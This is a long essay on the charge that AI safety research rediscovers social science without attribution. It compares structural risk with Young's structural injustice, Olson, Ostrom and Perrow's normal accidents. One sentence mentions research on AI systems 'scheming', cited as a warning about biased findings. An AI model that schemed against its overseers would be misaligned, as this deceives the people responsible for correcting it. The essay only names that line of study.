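# The charge that AI safety research rediscovers social science without attribution

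## What the complaint says and how it can be tested

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Researchers publish it in papers, laboratory reports and online forums such as LessWrong. Much of it developed outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a journalistic account of the field, traces modern work on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values) to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. A few academics, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, later brought the subject to mainstream researchers. AI companies now do a large share of the work, alongside non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Some researchers post their findings first on LessWrong, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment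 Forum, because even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish anything. The venue matters because it is normally a journal's referee who tells an author that somebody else had the idea first. Forum commenters can do this too, but only if they have read the older work.

Structural risk arises from the incentives and institutions around AI, even when nobody misuses a system and no system malfunctions. Suppose several companies each want six months to test a new model, but each knows a rival may release first, so they all cut testing to two months. Every company has acted sensibly given what the others were likely to do, yet the public ends up with less well-tested systems than anybody wanted. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe brought the term into AI policy in a 2019 article. AI safety research comes closest to social science on this subject, since sociologists, economists and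 political scientists have studied unintended outcomes for well over a century.

Critics say that AI safety researchers who write about social science topics present as new what social scientists worked out long ago, and do not credit them. A blunt version of the complaint appeared on LessWrong, in a comment on *Publish or perish* (2023), a post by the AI professor David Krueger urging safety researchers to write for academic readers. The commenter, a self-described outsider who had been posting on the forum for almost a year, wrote of "breath-taking ignorance of existing work in relevant fields", agreeing with another outsider who had asked the community not to waste time "reinventing what is already common". A third participant, who writes for both journals and forums, made the point more mildly and more usefully, saying that it is easy to believe you are making progress on work that referees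 would quickly dismiss as "duplicative of work you're unaware of".

The outsider's comment proves little on its own. Its only example is a discussion of "semiotic physics", which the commenter understood as an attempt to describe language models with the mathematics of complex dynamics. The commenter insisted that other people had thought of this before but named none of them, and the example has nothing to do with social science. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing make a related complaint that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, seldom engage with the established venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Another group of researchers warns that the study of "scheming" in AI systems may repeat the errors of the people who tried to teach language to apes 50 years ago. This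 warning is about forgetting how easily people who expect a result will find it, not about credit, since the ape researchers have plenty of citations.

The general complaint is fairly common and covers much more than structural risk. Whether it holds for structural risk depends on the particular ideas and texts.

### Four accusations and what each would need

Complaints of this kind tend to conflate four accusations that carry very different degrees of blame. A critic would need different evidence for each.

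The mildest form of the charge is independent rediscovery, in which an author states an already published idea without having learned it from the earlier source. To establish this, a critic has to produce the earlier text and show that the later author probably never met the idea, even second-hand. The second step is hard because a missing citation is equally consistent with ignorance and concealment. Useful evidence includes drafts, the author's own account of where the idea came from, and a laborious derivation that nobody who had read the original would have bothered to work through.

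The charge of careless omission is that the author knew the earlier work and did not bother to name it, or would have found it with an ordinary search. The critic must support this with evidence, such as that introductory textbooks contain the source, that the author cited it in another paper, or that a reader pointed it out and the author left the text as it was. How easy a source is to find depends heavily on vocabulary, since a nutritionist who has never heard the term "numerical integration" can hardly search for it.

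Knowing appropriation means that the author took the idea from the earlier source and passed it off as original. It is the only one of the four accusations that necessarily implies dishonesty, and it needs the most evidence. The critic has to show that the author had read the source before writing, which might be proved by correspondence, copied phrases or, best of all, copied mistakes. The critic also has to point to a claim of originality in the published text. Even a close resemblance is not enough, because two people who reason correctly about the same problem will often reach the same answer.

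Showing that an author renamed a known idea doesn't establish how the author behaved, since the renaming could have been done in ignorance, in bad faith, or with full citation. The natural test for renaming is to replace the new term with the old one throughout and check whether the truth of any claim or the outcome of any prediction changes. If nothing changes, the author has supplied only a label; otherwise the author has added to the idea, and the critic ought to say how much.

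Three of these accusations depend partly on what somebody knew or could have known, which outsiders can rarely establish. It is therefore better to start with the idea and ask four questions about it. Did somebody state it earlier? Was the earlier idea the same? Did the later author credit the earlier work? If not, what did anybody lose?

Disputes about rediscovery usually stall over whether two ideas are the same. Almost any idea has a precursor if one describes it loosely enough. The idea that competition can leave all the competitors worse off is very old, but a claim about which kinds of competition do so, and how a regulator could tell, may be quite recent. A critic alleging rediscovery will be tempted to describe both ideas as loosely as possible, while an author who wants to show originality will dwell on every difference of detail. A fair comparison looks at the claims on which each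 text's argument depends.

Attribution means naming the earlier source of an idea where one uses the idea. Listing a book in the bibliography without connecting it to the argument it anticipated does not count. Robert Merton, the American sociologist who did much to found the sociology of science, thought that attribution was the only property a scientist had. He wrote in 1977, in a passage reprinted by Today in Science History, that a scientist's claim "resides only in the recognition accorded by peers" through reference to the work. Scientists give their results away and get citations in return. Citations also help readers find the earlier author's evidence, the objections colleagues raised and the attempted fixes that failed. Without them, readers may have to repeat that work.

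### Tai's formula

A case from medicine illustrates the four questions clearly because the idea involved is simple. To find out how a patient's body handles sugar, doctors give a glucose drink and take blood at intervals. The glucose readings, plotted against time, form a curve, and the area under the curve summarizes the response. In 1994 M. M. Tai published a paper in *Diabetes Care* with a "mathematical model" for finding that area. The abstract, reprinted in Discover's *Clueless doctor sleeps through math class, reinvents calculus*, describes dividing the area into small rectangles and triangles, whose areas can be found with simple geometry, and adding them up.

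Take two neighbouring readings, y₁ at time t₁ and y₂ at time t₂. The rectangle has the area y₁(t₂ − t₁) and the triangle on top of it has the area ½(y₂ − y₁)(t₂ − t₁). Their sum is

½(y₁ + y₂)(t₂ − t₁),

which is the area of a trapezoid with parallel sides y₁ and y₂. To add up such trapezoids is to apply the trapezoidal rule, a standard method of numerical integration that students meet in a first course on calculus. With glucose readings of 5, 8 and 6 units at 0, 30 and 60 minutes, the first strip comes to 150 for the rectangle and 45 for the triangle, or 195. The trapezoid formula gives ½ × 13 × 30, again 195. In the second strip the curve falls, the triangle counts as negative, and both calculations give 210.

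Later that year *Diabetes Care* printed several letters from readers, including one by Monaco and Anderson titled "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule". Tai replied that she had worked out the method independently in 1981, during a session with a statistical adviser, and had published it because colleagues who were already using it wanted something to cite.

Somebody had certainly stated the idea earlier. It is also the same idea, which is normally a matter of judgement but can be proved here with algebra. Tai added rectangles and triangles where the textbooks add trapezoids, but the two sums are identical for every possible set of readings. Tai did not credit the trapezoidal rule by name, and the abstract calls the procedure "Tai's Model".

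It is less clear what anyone lost. The formula is correct, and no clinician got a wrong figure by using it in place of the trapezoidal rule. But a reader of Tai's paper would miss much of what mathematicians know about that rule. It underestimates the area where the curve arches and overestimates it where the curve sags. For a smooth curve, taking blood samples twice as often cuts the error to roughly a quarter, and Simpson's rule often does better with the same readings. Tai also checked the formula against areas measured on a graph, which nobody who recognised the rule would have thought necessary.

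Despite these losses, Tai's redundant paper brought a real gain, because it taught a rule from elementary calculus to some of the people who needed it and hadn't learned it. Tai's colleagues had evidently lacked a method they could cite, and the confusion extended beyond one research centre. Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995), in *The use of areas under curves in diabetes research*, wrote that several recent articles in the diabetes literature suggested that "many investigators are unclear" about such areas. They covered basics, including what a curve is, how to calculate the area under it and whether to subtract the patient's starting value first.

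By Tai's own account, the paper independently rediscovered the trapezoidal rule and renamed it. A charge of carelessness is also fair, since so many textbooks contain the rule and a statistical adviser was in the room. Nothing suggests appropriation. The headline in Discover, which adds that Tai named the result "after herself", combines charges of ignorance, negligence and vanity in one joke. It also overstates the case, because the trapezoidal rule is an approximation method that requires no calculus.

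*Diabetes Care* is a peer-reviewed journal, and the referees who approved the paper were presumably experts on diabetes. This bears on AI safety research because referees catch duplication when they know the field in which the earlier work was done, and a paper that unknowingly repeats work from a distant discipline is especially likely to go to referees who don't know that discipline.

### Merton and Sorokin on forgetting

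Tai's paper looks absurd because the rule is so familiar, but in the early 1960s Merton argued that repeated discovery is the normal course of science. He used the word "multiples" for discoveries that several scientists make without access to one another's work. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed about 150 of them in 1922. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton, gives the example of Henry Cavendish. Many of his findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists then made them again. If individual genius explained discovery, this should hardly ever happen. Merton concluded that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that "singletons", those made only once, need a special explanation.

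It is hard to see what evidence could count against that last step, since one can always say of an apparent singleton that somebody else would have made the discovery eventually. The weaker claim is enough here. When many people work on similar problems with similar tools, some will make the same discovery without theft or laziness. Merton would therefore expect some ideas to appear twice, and a critic who shows only that one did has not shown that anyone was dishonest or careless.

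Merton's thesis about multiples, or independent discoveries of the same thing, was itself a multiple. Merton (1963) remarked that scientists, historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all pointed out "time and again" that multiples occur. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which, came across Merton's 1961 article on the subject in the *New Scientist*. In *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, Garfield (2004) recalled that the article supported his interest in using the index to demonstrate "unwitting replications in science". The index works well for this when two groups of authors cite some of the same papers, but it cannot connect groups that share no references, as Tai shared none with the numerical analysts.

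A missing citation is sometimes a sign that an idea has succeeded. Merton (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, defined "obliteration by incorporation" as the disappearance of the source of an idea, method or finding once the idea has become part of accepted knowledge. People who use the trapezoidal rule, for example, don't usually cite its inventor. The same happened to Merton's own coinages. People speak of a self-fulfilling prophecy without thinking of the sociologist who popularized the phrase, and Calhoun (2010), in *Robert K. Merton*, notes that many of his contributions became part of everyday sociological practice with no continuing attribution.

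This gives AI safety researchers a defence, since they may say it is now common knowledge that incentives can defeat good intentions and that common knowledge needs no citation. Obliteration does excuse a missing citation, but not a claim of originality. Tai drew letters to the journal because she presented the rule as new, and nobody would have written if she had simply applied it. Anyone who examines a suspected rediscovery should therefore look for claims of originality as well as gaps in the references.

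One also cannot assume that obliteration has happened in a given case. Merton thought it explained why later authors paid little attention to his early contributions to the focus group, the guided group discussion that market researchers now use. The citations do not support this, and look more like those of work that was neglected and then found readers again. To explain why authors were still citing his book *Social Theory and Social Structure* 30 years after it came out, Merton suggested that obliteration might be less common in the social sciences than in the natural sciences. He then admitted that nobody knew whether this was so, and that he was "explaining one unknown by another".

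An angry version of the complaint long predates the dispute over AI and was aimed at social science itself. Pitirim Sorokin, a Russian-born sociologist at Harvard, opened *Fads and Foibles in Modern Sociology and Related Sciences* (1956) by accusing colleagues of "amnesia" and a "discoverer's complex". He called them new Columbuses, arguing that they had forgotten their predecessors and so kept announcing discoveries those predecessors had already made. He also attacked their jargon, which suggests that he saw forgetting and renaming as related vices. Gans returned to the theme a generation later in *Sociological amnesia*, again writing about sociology.

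Members of the disciplines that AI safety researchers are accused of ignoring have therefore made the same accusation against their own colleagues. This does not excuse the safety researchers, but it means critics cannot assume that the social scientist they want credited had the idea first. The sensible test is whether the later author could have used an earlier statement of the idea, even if it was not the earliest. Critics often blame the insularity of the safety community, which has its own forums, funders and friendships. But sociologists also overlook earlier work, despite their journals, referees and long apprenticeships, so to support this explanation critics would need to show that safety researchers do so more often. That would require comparing a list of lapses on LessWrong with a similar list from elsewhere. Critics and safety researchers also disagree about whether rediscovery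 does much harm.

Sorokin's colleagues shared a vocabulary with the predecessors they forgot. Computer scientists who write about incentives and institutions often use different terms from earlier social scientists, so a search for the new terms may find nothing even where the older literature is large. A test of the complaint should therefore start with what an author claims about structural risk, whatever terms the author uses.

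## Structural risk and theories of social structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), a short article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, brought structural risk into AI policy. Writing in Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, they argued that analysts were sorting the dangers of AI into too few categories. One was misuse, such as faking a video of a politician or fitting a drone with explosives. The other was accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and crashing. People who worried about misuse wanted to keep dangerous research away from bad actors, while people who worried about accidents wanted systems that engineers could understand and that would not break down in unfamiliar conditions.

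Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. As a counterexample, they cited the railways at the start of the First World War. European armies relied on interlocking railway timetables, so a government had to decide quickly whether to mobilize and could not mobilize partially. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis in which most governments thought they were defending themselves into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe admitted that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example only has to be possible to show that the two categories leave something out.

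Zwetsloot and Dafoe also proposed a test for whether a risk is structural, which is to ask what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. The categories of misuse and accident focus on a single agent, such as a criminal or an impatient engineer, who could have made harm much less likely by acting differently. They thought that in many situations such a change would barely affect the risk. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The test makes the idea more specific than the general remark that incentives matter, because people can argue about whether a given risk passes it.

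### Two directions of cause

AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. The clearest example in the article is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI let a rival process enough data to track a state's missile launchers and submarines, that state might fear losing its weapons in a first strike. In a crisis, it would have a reason to escalate early, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war need not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this was, and added less dramatic cases. AI might help big companies more than small ones, creating monopolies, or make it cheaper to replace workers with machines.

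The situation people work in also changes how they build and use AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressures.

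Regulators and courts can alter such pressures within a country, but no authority can do so between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted governments to work on shared norms and institutions while relations were still fairly calm. They cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that rivals can sometimes create them.

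Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge fairly openly that they draw on social science, though in very general terms. They chose the word "structural" because their perspective deals with "what social scientists often refer to as 'structure'". They also invite social scientists and historians to join the discussion, since many of them spend their careers studying how segregation or war can come about without anyone intending it. But they name no theorist of structure in the text. Lawfare articles cite sources through hyperlinks, so a link might lead to one, but a reader of the text alone would not learn whom to read next.

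Ignorance is unlikely to explain the omission. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, had published on the causes of war and on the role of technology in history. They applied a concept from their own discipline to AI and acknowledged the discipline, but named none of its scholars. Of the four possible accusations, only careless omission has much chance of being right, and it is a minor fault in a short article for a general audience.

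### What sociologists meant by structure

Sociologists use "structure" for the lasting arrangements within which people act, and "agency" for people's capacity to act otherwise. Much of social theory is an argument about which explains more. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens, whose main statement is *The Constitution of Society* (1984), rejected the choice between them. In a passage reproduced in Generation Online's *The concept of structure*, he wrote that structure is "both the medium and the outcome" of what people do, an idea he called the duality of structure. The usual example is language. A speaker needs grammar to say anything, and by speaking grammatically helps keep that grammar in existence.

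Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of causation look rather like this duality, except that they treat the directions as separate questions, whereas Giddens regarded them as one process. The Uber engineers responded to competition by switching off the brake, which made their car look better and presumably increased the pressure on engineers at rival firms. The same act is therefore an example of both directions, and an analyst who classifies it under only one will miss how responding to competitive pressure creates more of it.

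Johan Galtung, founder of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, was more interested in harm. Galtung (1969), in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, described "structural violence", which *Inequality, Culture, and Violence*, an assessment of his legacy, explains as systematic inequality of power and life chances built into society. Galtung's test was whether people could have avoided the harm. Probably nobody could have prevented a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century, but if somebody dies of it in a world with plenty of effective medicine, Galtung would call the death violent, even though no particular person caused it. The concept draws attention to harm that is already happening, which people can easily overlook when they talk about risk, though many readers will feel that it stretches the word "violence" too far.

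The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young came closest to what AI safety researchers now discuss. Her *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two. A developer has bought Sandy's building and plans to convert it into condominiums. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a flat closer to work. The few flats near the mall are too expensive, and most of the affordable ones are on the far side of the city, so she needs a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from her job, but the landlord asks for a deposit of three months' rent. Sandy has spent her savings on the down payment for the car and now faces homelessness.

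Young concluded that Sandy suffers an injustice caused by the normal behaviour of renters, buyers, lenders, developers and planners. Nobody in the story treats her badly. An agent at the apartment-finding service even goes out of his way to help her, and the landlord asks for a standard deposit. Sandy hasn't been foolish, and her trouble isn't a freak accident, because anyone who knew the local housing market could have predicted that some people would end up in her position.

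Young built her account of structure from other people's work and named her sources. She took from John Rawls the idea that justice concerns the basic structure of society, from the sociologist Peter Blau the picture of society as a space of connected positions, and from Giddens the point that people reproduce structures by acting within them. Jean-Paul Sartre supplied the term "counter-finalities" for collective results that nobody intends and that may defeat everyone's purposes, an idea very close to structural risk. A critic who credits Young with the general idea that harm can arise without a wrongdoer would repeat, on a small scale, the mistake that Sorokin complained about.

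### Responsibility without blame

Young's own contribution concerns what people should do about such harms. Courts and most of us use what she called a liability model. We look for an agent whose voluntary action caused the harm, and once we find one, we usually absolve everyone else. Young wanted to keep this model for landlords who discriminate and factory managers who beat workers. But it cannot deal with Sandy's case, because nobody can trace which buyer or planner caused which part of her difficulty.

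In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) proposed an alternative, the social connection model. The model holds that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are to blame. Finding one party guilty does not excuse the rest. Because the process is still running, the point of assigning responsibility is to change what happens next, which may mean questioning practices that everybody regards as normal. No one can change the process alone, so taking responsibility means joining with others, usually in politics. Even the victims share this responsibility, since they have the strongest interest in reform and often know most about what is wrong.

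Young applied the model to clothes factories. The American retailer J.C. Penney contracted with more than 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries, many of which passed the work on to smaller firms. A factory owner at the bottom of such a chain may truthfully say that higher wages would put the firm out of business, because competitors would undercut it. State-enforced labour standards let employers who want to treat workers decently do so without being undersold by those who don't. The argument that AI companies need common rules to stop them from racing is very nearly the same, with safety testing in place of wages.

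An obvious objection is that the model makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young replied in the 2003 lecture that people should consider their connection to the injustice, their power over it, how much they gain from it, and their interest in changing it. A zoning official can do more about Sandy's position than a tenant can, and an affluent home buyer can adapt to reform without much hardship. These considerations help people decide where to direct their efforts, but not how much effort is enough.

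### Whether the two ideas are the same

Structural risk and structural injustice share their central features. In both, many people acting within accepted rules can cause harm without any of them intending it, correcting one person will not remove the harm, and the remedy requires coordination. Young had published all of these points by 2005.

Structural risk and structural injustice differ in what they measure. Suppose that a race between AI companies creates a 2 per cent annual chance of a disaster that would harm everybody equally. This is a serious structural risk but hardly a structural injustice, because for Young an injustice puts some groups under threat of domination or deprivation while it gives others power or abundance. Now suppose that a treaty ends the race, and landlords everywhere adopt the same carefully tested program for screening tenants, which turns down people in Sandy's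 position. The risk of disaster has fallen but the injustice has grown, and a regulator who used one term for both would not notice that anything had got worse.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also started from different people than Young did. They asked what puts pressure on "decision-makers", including well-intentioned and competent ones, to take risks. Young asked what limits the options of somebody who makes very few decisions that affect others. As a result, the two accounts also differ in how they judge normal conditions. An analyst of structural risk may have no objection to a structure that produces no disaster, whereas Young thought that a structure could be unjust while working as usual.

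The two concepts are closer in places. Monopoly and the displacement of workers, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned briefly, are as much matters of unfair position as of risk, and Young would have had plenty to say about them. But Young had no account of how a new technology changes the balance between attack and defence, or forces a choice between a system's safety and its performance. Most of the Lawfare article is about such questions. Replacing "structural risk" with "structural injustice" throughout would make its section on nuclear weapons nonsensical, so by this test the article does more than rename Young's concept.

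If the article has an uncredited source, it is more likely to come from the study of international relations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether a technology makes defensive actions hard to distinguish from offensive ones. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis had made this question central to the study of war. He combined it with whether attack or defence has the advantage, and worked out how dangerous each of the four combinations would be. States are safest when defence has the advantage and rivals can recognize it as defence. The Lawfare article gives readers Jervis's question without his answers, which is a real loss, though a political scientist could quickly supply them.

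No named critic seems to have accused Zwetsloot and Dafoe of repeating Young, though the comparison follows naturally from the general complaint that AI safety researchers ignore social theory. Judging by the texts, the two ideas overlap but are not the same. The stronger criticism is that later safety writers needed the part of Young's work that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had no reason to use.

### An argument about blame

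In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, posted on LessWrong, Krueger (2023) argued that most of the risk of human extinction from AI is structural, "like climate change". He disliked the word "accident" because it seemed to absolve developers who should have known better, and "misuse" because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thought most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little extra risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

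Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the word "structural" removes blame more than "accident" does. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, but "structural" suggests that no specific person or organization was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but worried that without the structural description, people would think developers merely had to be more careful and would overlook the incentives to be careless. Another participant asked who, then, "killed the world" if nobody is culpable or responsible.

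Young had addressed this difficulty 20 years earlier, but nobody in the thread mentioned her. The participants wanted a word that would describe the incentives and also assign the right amount of blame. They tried "negligence" and "recklessness", and Krueger included a slide of legal terms for culpability. All of these terms belong to what Young called the liability model. Rob Bensinger, one of the participants, saw a weakness in this model. A researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" may not feel reckless at work and so conclude that the warning is meant for somebody else. Young had noticed the same reaction among executives accused over sweatshops, which was one of her reasons for separating responsibility from blame.

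Young's distinction would have given safety writers an answer to a common excuse. The head of an AI company may say that if it slowed down, its rivals would carry on regardless. This has some force as a defence against blame but very little as a reply to Young, because somebody who has that much power over the process and profits from it has a particular responsibility to work for rules that would bind the rivals too. Engineers, investors and customers would have smaller responsibilities of the same kind.

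Quoting Young would not have been enough, because her model deals with injustices that are already under way, where people can see the harm and correct the process that keeps producing it. People can't do this with a catastrophe that happens only once. They would have to accept responsibility while the connection between their actions and the harm was still a conjecture, which many of them would dispute. Safety writers who started from Young would therefore have had to work on a problem she had left open.

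### New names and older evidence

In the same thread, the researcher Scott Emmons asked where the term "structural" came from, since the system safety literature he knew used "systemic". A user called "mic" had first seen it in the 2019 Lawfare article, which was on the reading list of a popular introductory course, and quoted a paragraph that ends by attributing the word to "social scientists". The discussion of the term's origin ended there, without anyone asking which social scientists. Young had explained in a footnote to her 2003 lecture that she preferred "structural" to "systemic" because she thought "system" suggested something more bounded and unified than the housing market is.

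By then, other writers were treating Zwetsloot and Dafoe as the origin of the idea. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on European law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks and cites them for the last. Clarke (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, credits them generously and tries to clarify the concept. Clarke argues that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural unless one first defines a category and accepts that its edges will be vague. Krueger recommended this post as a good primer, directly below his own estimate that the large majority of the risk is structural.

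In a footnote to the avalanche comparison, Clarke wrote that the structural view is essentially the same idea as Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process". Critch, an AI safety researcher, had used this name in 2021 for a process that continues whichever agents perform its steps. A commenter in Krueger's thread proposed another name, "inadequate equilibrium", which Yudkowsky had used for a bad situation that nobody can improve by acting alone. Krueger sensibly rejected it as too specific and "insider jargon-y". The community now had at least three terms for closely related ideas, and economists had been studying the underlying problem since long before any of these terms appeared.

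The economist Mancur Olson set out the collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose that extra safety testing costs an AI company 8 units and produces benefits worth 20, shared equally by all the companies in the industry. With five companies, each gains only 4 from its own testing, so none will do it voluntarily. Yet if all five tested, each would pay 8 and receive 5 × 4 = 20, for a net gain of 12. With two companies, each would gain 10 from its own testing, so it would test even if the other did not.

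Olson's argument predicts that small groups can often provide for their common interests, while large ones usually need compulsion or private rewards for contributors. The phrase "robust agent-agnostic process" does not by itself supply this prediction. It matters for AI because only a few companies build the most advanced systems. If Olson was right, their problem should be easier to solve than that of an industry with thousands of firms, and it should become harder as more developers catch up. A safety researcher who knew only the newer terms might not consider how the number of companies affects the problem.

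The political scientist Elinor Ostrom then showed that even larger groups often do better than such arguments suggest. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared communities that shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. Some had ruined the resource, but others had managed it for centuries without selling it off or handing it to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade people to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villagers were about as tempted to overgraze as herders elsewhere, but they had made workable rules and could easily see who was breaking them by counting the cows.

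Ostrom found that the communities that lasted tended to have clear membership, rules users could change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and rose with repeated offences. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave their own list for international agreements on AI: a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them, and the power to punish violations credibly. Both lists include monitoring and punishment, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not mention letting the parties revise the rules or starting with light penalties, and Ostrom had evidence that both help.

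Ostrom's evidence may not carry over to AI. Törbel was a small village where families expected to be neighbours for generations, and one bad summer would not have destroyed the pasture for good. AI companies keep secrets from each other, and it is much harder to judge how thoroughly a rival has tested a model than to count a neighbour's cows. Still, Ostrom's cases show that even when no single agent could change an outcome by behaving differently, the agents together may be able to change it by agreeing on rules. Talk of robust processes can lead people to overlook this possibility.

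### Kilian's framework

The most ambitious attempt to turn structural risk into a theory is *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian 2024, revised 2025), by Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute. It divides structural risks into three categories. Some begin with existing social arrangements, such as programmers' habit of publishing their work openly, which could spread an unsafe model. Others begin with the AI system, as when social media recommendation algorithms shift users' political views. The third category, which Kilian added to the two that Clarke had taken from the Lawfare article, consists of harmful feedback loops. For example, competition between companies attracts public investment in AI on national security grounds, and the investment intensifies the competition.

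Kilian identified three driving forces, trust, power and incentives, and traced them from individuals up to the whole world. He also proposed an index of structural risk. It would combine measures of how fast AI is spreading, how far businesses and armed forces have adopted it, whether governments are making and carrying out good policy, and how much people and organizations depend on it. Researchers could then feed the results into simulations of how companies and states respond to each other. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, similarly saw structural risks as interdependent, which makes studying them one at a time misleading.

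This develops the idea further, and Kilian credited Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Clarke and Krueger for their contributions. His long list of references includes work on complex systems, planning and technology policy, but not Giddens, Galtung, Young, Olson or Ostrom. The omission matters when Kilian sorts risks by whether the structure or the technology came first, which he conceded is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". Giddens had devised the duality of structure to deal with the same kind of puzzle, and reading him might have persuaded Kilian to start with the feedback loops and drop the question of which came first.

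Kilian included "power asymmetries" in his definition of structural risk, which brings the concept much closer to structural injustice than the Lawfare article did. But the index he outlined doesn't measure who gains and who loses from the spread of AI, so two countries could get the same score even if one shared the losses widely and the other left them all to people like Sandy.

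## Normal accidents and the science of industrial safety

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that discussions of AI accidents covered only the last step in a chain of causes. Specialists in industrial accidents had already been studying the earlier causes for decades. The best known of them was Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of organizations, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and built a general theory on it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). If AI safety researchers have been repeating old work on accidents, it is most likely his work or that of his critics.

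Perrow's theory rests on two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In a system with interactive complexity, parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads quickly because the steps have a fixed order, nobody can pause the process, and there are few substitutes for a part that fails. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry from about 2001, gives examples of different combinations. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, or "linear" in his terms, so if it fails the engineers can understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can usually replace an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that such a system would sooner or later have an accident that no amount of care could prevent. He called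 this a normal accident because it is inherent in the system, though it may be very rare.

The argument depends on how fast possible interactions multiply. Three Mile Island had at least a thousand valves. A thousand valves form 499,500 pairs, and nobody can test what happens when each pair fails together, let alone each group of three. Almost all of these combinations are harmless, which is why the plant runs, but the operators cannot know in advance which ones are harmful.

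Perrow claims that adding safeguards to prevent such accidents can make matters worse. A backup is one more part that can fail or interact with the rest. It may also fail for the same reason as the part it backs up. Suppose that a seal on a rocket fails once in 1,000 launches. If two seals fail independently, both will fail together once in a million launches. But if severe cold stiffens both seals and makes them fail on one launch in 10,000, the pair will fail about a hundred times as often as the designers calculated. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) rejects much of Perrow's theory but agrees that safeguards can make matters worse. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986. The failure of one rubber seal led to the failure of its backup, and managers had approved a launch in cold weather partly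 because they were relying on the backup.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) reconstructs the accident. The trouble probably began when a faulty valve let water into equipment for cleaning the plant's feedwater. The steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, lost their normal water supply. Emergency pumps should have replaced it, but workers had left two valves closed after a routine test. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The company had installed a control-room indicator for this valve after an earlier failure. To save money, it had chosen one that showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed the valve was shut.

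More pumps then automatically began forcing water into the reactor. The operators saw low pressure in the core but high and rising pressure in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the cooling system. They had no gauge for the water level in the core. They feared letting the pressurizer fill completely, which could do serious damage, so they cut the flow by about half. The core overheated, and more than half of it melted. Meanwhile, so many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind. A newcomer who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what was wrong.

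Perrow counted four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth involved a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, blamed the operators, and a presidential commission mostly did too. Perrow replied that the operators had done what their training and some of the manufacturer's experts recommended. He wrote in his book that "the system caused the accident, not the operators." *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay comparing him with the engineer Nancy Leveson, quotes this line as typical of his view.

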